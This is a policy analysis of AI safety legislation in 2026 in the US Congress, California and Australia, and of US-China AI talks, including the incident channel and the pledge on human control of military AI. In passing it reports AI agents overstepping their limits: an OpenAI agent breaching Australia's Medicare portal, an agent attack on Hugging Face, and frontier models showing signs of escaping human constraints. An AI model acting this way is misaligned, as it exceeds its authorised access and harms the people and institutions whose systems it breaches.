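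A leak in October gave these critics an example. Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which had publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

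### Disagreement over remedies and state laws

Even senators who wanted a law had not agreed on one by late September. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed over how far it should go and that Cantwell had publicly raised concerns. By September 29, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

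The draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating would have given developers a duty of care, which would legally require them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked for proof of those steps and sent in government auditors. Negotiators also considered giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model. The courts' role was important to Cruz, who objected that Warner's bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority and preferred "independent judges."

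Senators also could not agree on the kill switch, although it looks simpler. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyzes drug prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected to the bill's scope, and a narrower definition of advanced AI might address his objection, but it would not settle who should control the switch. Kennedy wanted to leave control to the companies, while Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown.

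Most of these negotiations involve a dispute over state laws. Companies would rather follow one national standard than many different ones, and earlier in 2026 the White House had asked Congress for a national framework that would displace much of the state legislation, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). Part of the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. In their September letter, advocacy groups asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

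Politicians in both parties have opposed federal limits on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a broad override of state laws. Of a proposal to block state laws for three years, he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

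None of the three main bills under discussion in December would override stronger state laws. Safety advocates had asked for state laws to be left in place, but this may make a bipartisan deal harder. Many Republicans and much of the industry hoped to gain an override from a federal law, and without one they have less reason to accept new duties for developers.

### The calendar and the votes

On September 11, when Solender reported on Congress's alarm, the House had four working days left before the election. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy said an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Even a bill with a clear majority would have had trouble passing in that time.

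From January, Democrats will have more time but not enough votes to act alone. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need if they all supported a bill and every member voted.

| | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
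| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Four Republican senators seem open to a moderate bill, since Kennedy and Hawley have each proposed some form of binding rule, and Cruz and Thune say they want one. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because members who support a bill in principle may not vote against a president of their own party. Trump holds the veto until January 2029, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) points out that supporters could attach an AI measure to a spending or defense bill that he would be reluctant to reject.

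Democrats also disagree about how to organize the work. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders in the House, seeking to protect their own authority, have lobbied against a similar panel there. A new House caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members from both parties. It plans to examine AI incidents as they happen and inform Congress's response.

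Congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's signature, and House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Such oversight could give legislators a better picture of AI capabilities than they had in 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), from December 4, predicts that Democrats will get some help from skeptical Republicans but will find it hard to pass legislation, because Congress moves slowly and Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

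### California and Australia

California was able to respond faster because it already had a law governing frontier developers. The law, enacted in September 2025, ten months before the break-in, required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The suit asks a court to judge past conduct, so it does not depend on agreement about superintelligence. If California won, other developers would have a financial reason to contain their agents, whatever Congress did.

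Australia had a more direct reason to act. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher AI rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

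Australian politicians also had no leading domestic AI developer to protect, so they could demand more from OpenAI without worrying that they were helping China take the lead. For the same reason, their influence is limited. Australia can set conditions for companies that operate there, but it cannot decide how fast OpenAI trains its next model in the United States.

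## What the United States and China have agreed as their views changed

The American and Chinese governments could influence the pace of AI far more than Australia's, because nearly all the leading developers are based in their countries. In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. By early December they had agreed to talk about AI's risks and tell each other about incidents, but had not limited what either country's developers may build.

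### How the talks began

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that an earlier attempt, a 2024 meeting in Geneva, stalled. They advise both governments to send technical experts along with senior officials. By May 2026, better models had given the governments a new reason to try. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published the day before the Beijing summit, pointed out that models such as Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Chinese models would probably soon be as capable, and criminals could misuse a model from either country.

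After the summit, China announced that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had not yet formally confirmed the agreement. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This shared concern was an easy place to start because neither government had to accuse the other of anything.

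On September 20, four days before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said he wanted the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents and to have "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The US trade representative said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion.

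*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as the first of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. They were instead part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). This put AI on the agenda of officials who already met regularly, but it also means a trade dispute could interrupt the safety talks.

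### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own account of the Washington summit, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The passages are nearly identical except for the name of the technology.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
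| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake. He now calls AI of every kind "super intelligence", so the SI Dialogue is about AI in general, despite its name.

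The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term. According to Mint, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. State news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence". The name matters little, but if the governments can describe a single meeting differently, they could also disagree about what counts as an incident, which would matter in a crisis.

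InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted that the White House text of the agreement did not specify when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would have to share. The channel also depends on each government knowing what its own developers have done. In October the US government was still considering whether to make developers report incidents, so it could not be sure of hearing about one in time to warn China.

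Neither text limits the pace of AI development or model capabilities, and neither provides for inspections. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

### What happened in November

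It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a round of the dialogue for November 27. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still treated it as a future event on November 24. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. The Korea Times had interpreted the "next exchange" as the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, which took place on November 19.

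Bessent had set out the American plans in a speech on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, which the leaders had agreed to more than six weeks earlier, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working.

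The Shenzhen meeting produced two further claims, both from the American side. Trump told reporters on November 20 that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

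On the same day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account of the meeting, China refers to keeping AI under human control but not to military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

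The leaders could put a shared view in writing when they wanted to. In Shenzhen they joined Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That declaration is common knowledge among the three governments. The understanding on military AI is weaker because only the United States has described it in public, so an American general has little reason to rely on China's promise.

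### What Chinese texts show about Chinese leaders

Xi told Trump in September that "AI must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen and called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023, so Xi's remarks show that this is settled Chinese policy, not that he became more worried in 2026.

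On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026).

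Qiushi's main readers are Chinese officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a remark to a visiting president. Those officials can at least infer from it that they can discuss extinction from AI without embarrassment. The essay does not establish that Xi believes in the danger or would give anything up to avoid it. A party journal can print a warning to test an idea, or to support China's claim to a leading role in writing global rules. The planning agency's statement will be easier to judge once the standards exist. If they require a developer to stop when a model fails a test, they will show that the government is willing to give something up for safety.

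Chinese officials have also been inconsistent. In September the foreign ministry dismissed American company leaders' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reports. The ministry may have objected more to the proposed remedy than to the idea that AI is dangerous, because Amodei's plan would still have denied China advanced chips. Officials' views may also have changed between September and November, or the ministry and the journal may disagree.

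Some Chinese scholars have described shared dangers in more detail. A document from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, warns that a cyber incident caused by AI could look like deliberate escalation and that AI might help small groups make biological weapons. In RAND's simulated attack on Los Angeles, officials could not tell whether a rogue AI or China was responsible. An incident channel between the two countries could help in such a case, even if neither slowed its AI development.

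A government that warns about the dangers of AI can also look as if it is falling behind. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. If Chinese leaders interpret the request for talks the same way, an American warning about AI could encourage them to press on with developing it.

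### How Trump's position moved

Hours before the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). According to China's account of the meeting, he said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Stan quotes both, but the second is a Chinese paraphrase, and the White House had not yet published its own account.

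By November he had gone from wanting no new guardrails to promising joint ones. Yet he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. He also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails.

These statements are compatible if Trump, like a player in a trust game, objects mainly to limits that bind the United States without binding China. But the timing allows for other explanations. His party had just lost the midterm elections, and according to KJZZ, he was under pressure over a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Supporting "joint guardrails" also doesn't commit him to anything until their terms are written down.

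Meanwhile, his administration kept trying to widen the gap. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, had warned in September that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. His description is fair, and the American position gives China less reason to accept limits that would preserve that advantage.

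### Do the two governments fear the same things?

The most optimistic reading of these events is that the two governments already agree about the worst dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished in July, makes a version of this argument. It lists four risks that recur in official documents around the world: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation of opinion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. According to the article, countries are also converging on ways to manage these risks, such as extra scrutiny for models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations, tests before release, and prompt reports of serious incidents.

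The incident channel and Bessent's November plan to exchange testing methods support this argument. But governments that agree on a list of dangers can still have different incentives for each one. The United States and China both lose if terrorists get a biological weapon, so each has reason to secure its own models whatever the other does. A government may, however, want the capability for mass manipulation for itself. In cyberspace each government also suspects the other, and Bessent has called American AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

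Loss of control is the risk most closely tied to the pace of development, and the GCSP article calls it the most debated of the four. An agreement to reduce it might require both countries to slow down, which Trump has ruled out and China has dismissed. The two governments therefore agree most on the risks they can address with the fewest concessions.

The two countries also agree less on methods than the article implies. The American system for testing before release is voluntary, and the article's main Chinese example is a framework from a single research institute, Shanghai AI Lab. Neither shows that either government would block a model that failed. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That discussion would force them to say whether tests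 should be compulsory.

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues instead that rivalry currently makes enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries. In its view, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training, and the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. It adds that governments cannot reach agreements without a shared assessment of the risks.

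The point about China is stronger, though an inspection meant only to confirm that a developer had stopped would need less access. The point about the United States leaves out that a treaty could restrain Chinese developers, which American law cannot do. If American leaders came to fear an accident caused by a Chinese developer, they would have a reason to negotiate even if they could regulate their own companies well.

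Events up to December fit both accounts, because nothing the two governments have agreed needs enforcing. A country that ignores the incident channel gains little, and sharing a method for testing models reveals less than sharing the models. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and exclude export controls and open-source policy. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition. Only a measure that leaves one side worse off if the other cheats will really test the optimistic view.

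### Has the American lead bought caution?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team takes more precautions when everyone can see that it is well ahead, because it can do so and still stay ahead. Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the American lead. At the end of the September summit, he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year, maybe a year and a half, and that some people said two. He gave this as a reason to keep going and keep China out: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News).

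This conflates two kinds of openness. Sharing technology would shrink the lead, but showing China how large the lead is would not, provided the evidence did not reveal how American systems work. In the model, a laggard that knows it is far behind has less reason to take risks, so a confident leader should want its rival to know the size of the gap.

Trump's estimate is much longer than Representative McCaul's three to five months. In January, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap in computing power looks much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centers with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

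| What is compared | Who made the estimate | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Trump, September 2026 | 12 to 24 months |
| AI in general | McCaul, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| Best models since 2023 | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Chips | Bessent, November 2026 | Probably many years |
| Large data centers | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Chinese site has about 7% of the American site's capacity |

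These figures measure different things. Comparing two data centers does not give the ratio of the two countries' total computing power, and Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. Estimates based on public models leave out models that American companies have not released, so Trump could be right about the true gap. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of training their models on the outputs of American ones, which could help explain why a lead of years in chips might become a lead of months in models. Beijing denies the accusation.

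Believing that it has a long lead over China has not made the US government more cautious. McCaul is alarmed because he thinks the lead is short, while Trump thinks it is long and wants to extend it, so neither offers to use any of the lead for safety. Trump became more open to guardrails between September and November, but he still described China as second, so a change in how he saw the lead is unlikely to explain the shift.

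Companies' behavior is closer to the model's prediction, since OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the autumn. A delay uses up a smaller share of a longer lead. Anthropic's six weeks are about 12 percent of a one-year lead over China but a much larger share of the lead McCaul described. The lead over China may not have prompted the delays, though, because American companies' closest competitors are other American companies. When Sam Altman of OpenAI explained his company's slowdown in September, he wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News.

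This is only one case, and it doesn't meet two of the model's conditions. The model assumes both sides know the size of the gap, but Chinese commentators said China was gaining the upper hand. It also assumes the leader sees some value in precautions. Trump has called the danger a hoax, and a leader who believes that has no reason to give up any of a lead to avoid it, however large the lead is.

Unlike the laggard in the model, China has not given up either. Its companies are trying to close the gap in chips. The United States allows them to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under license, but Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because they were building their own.
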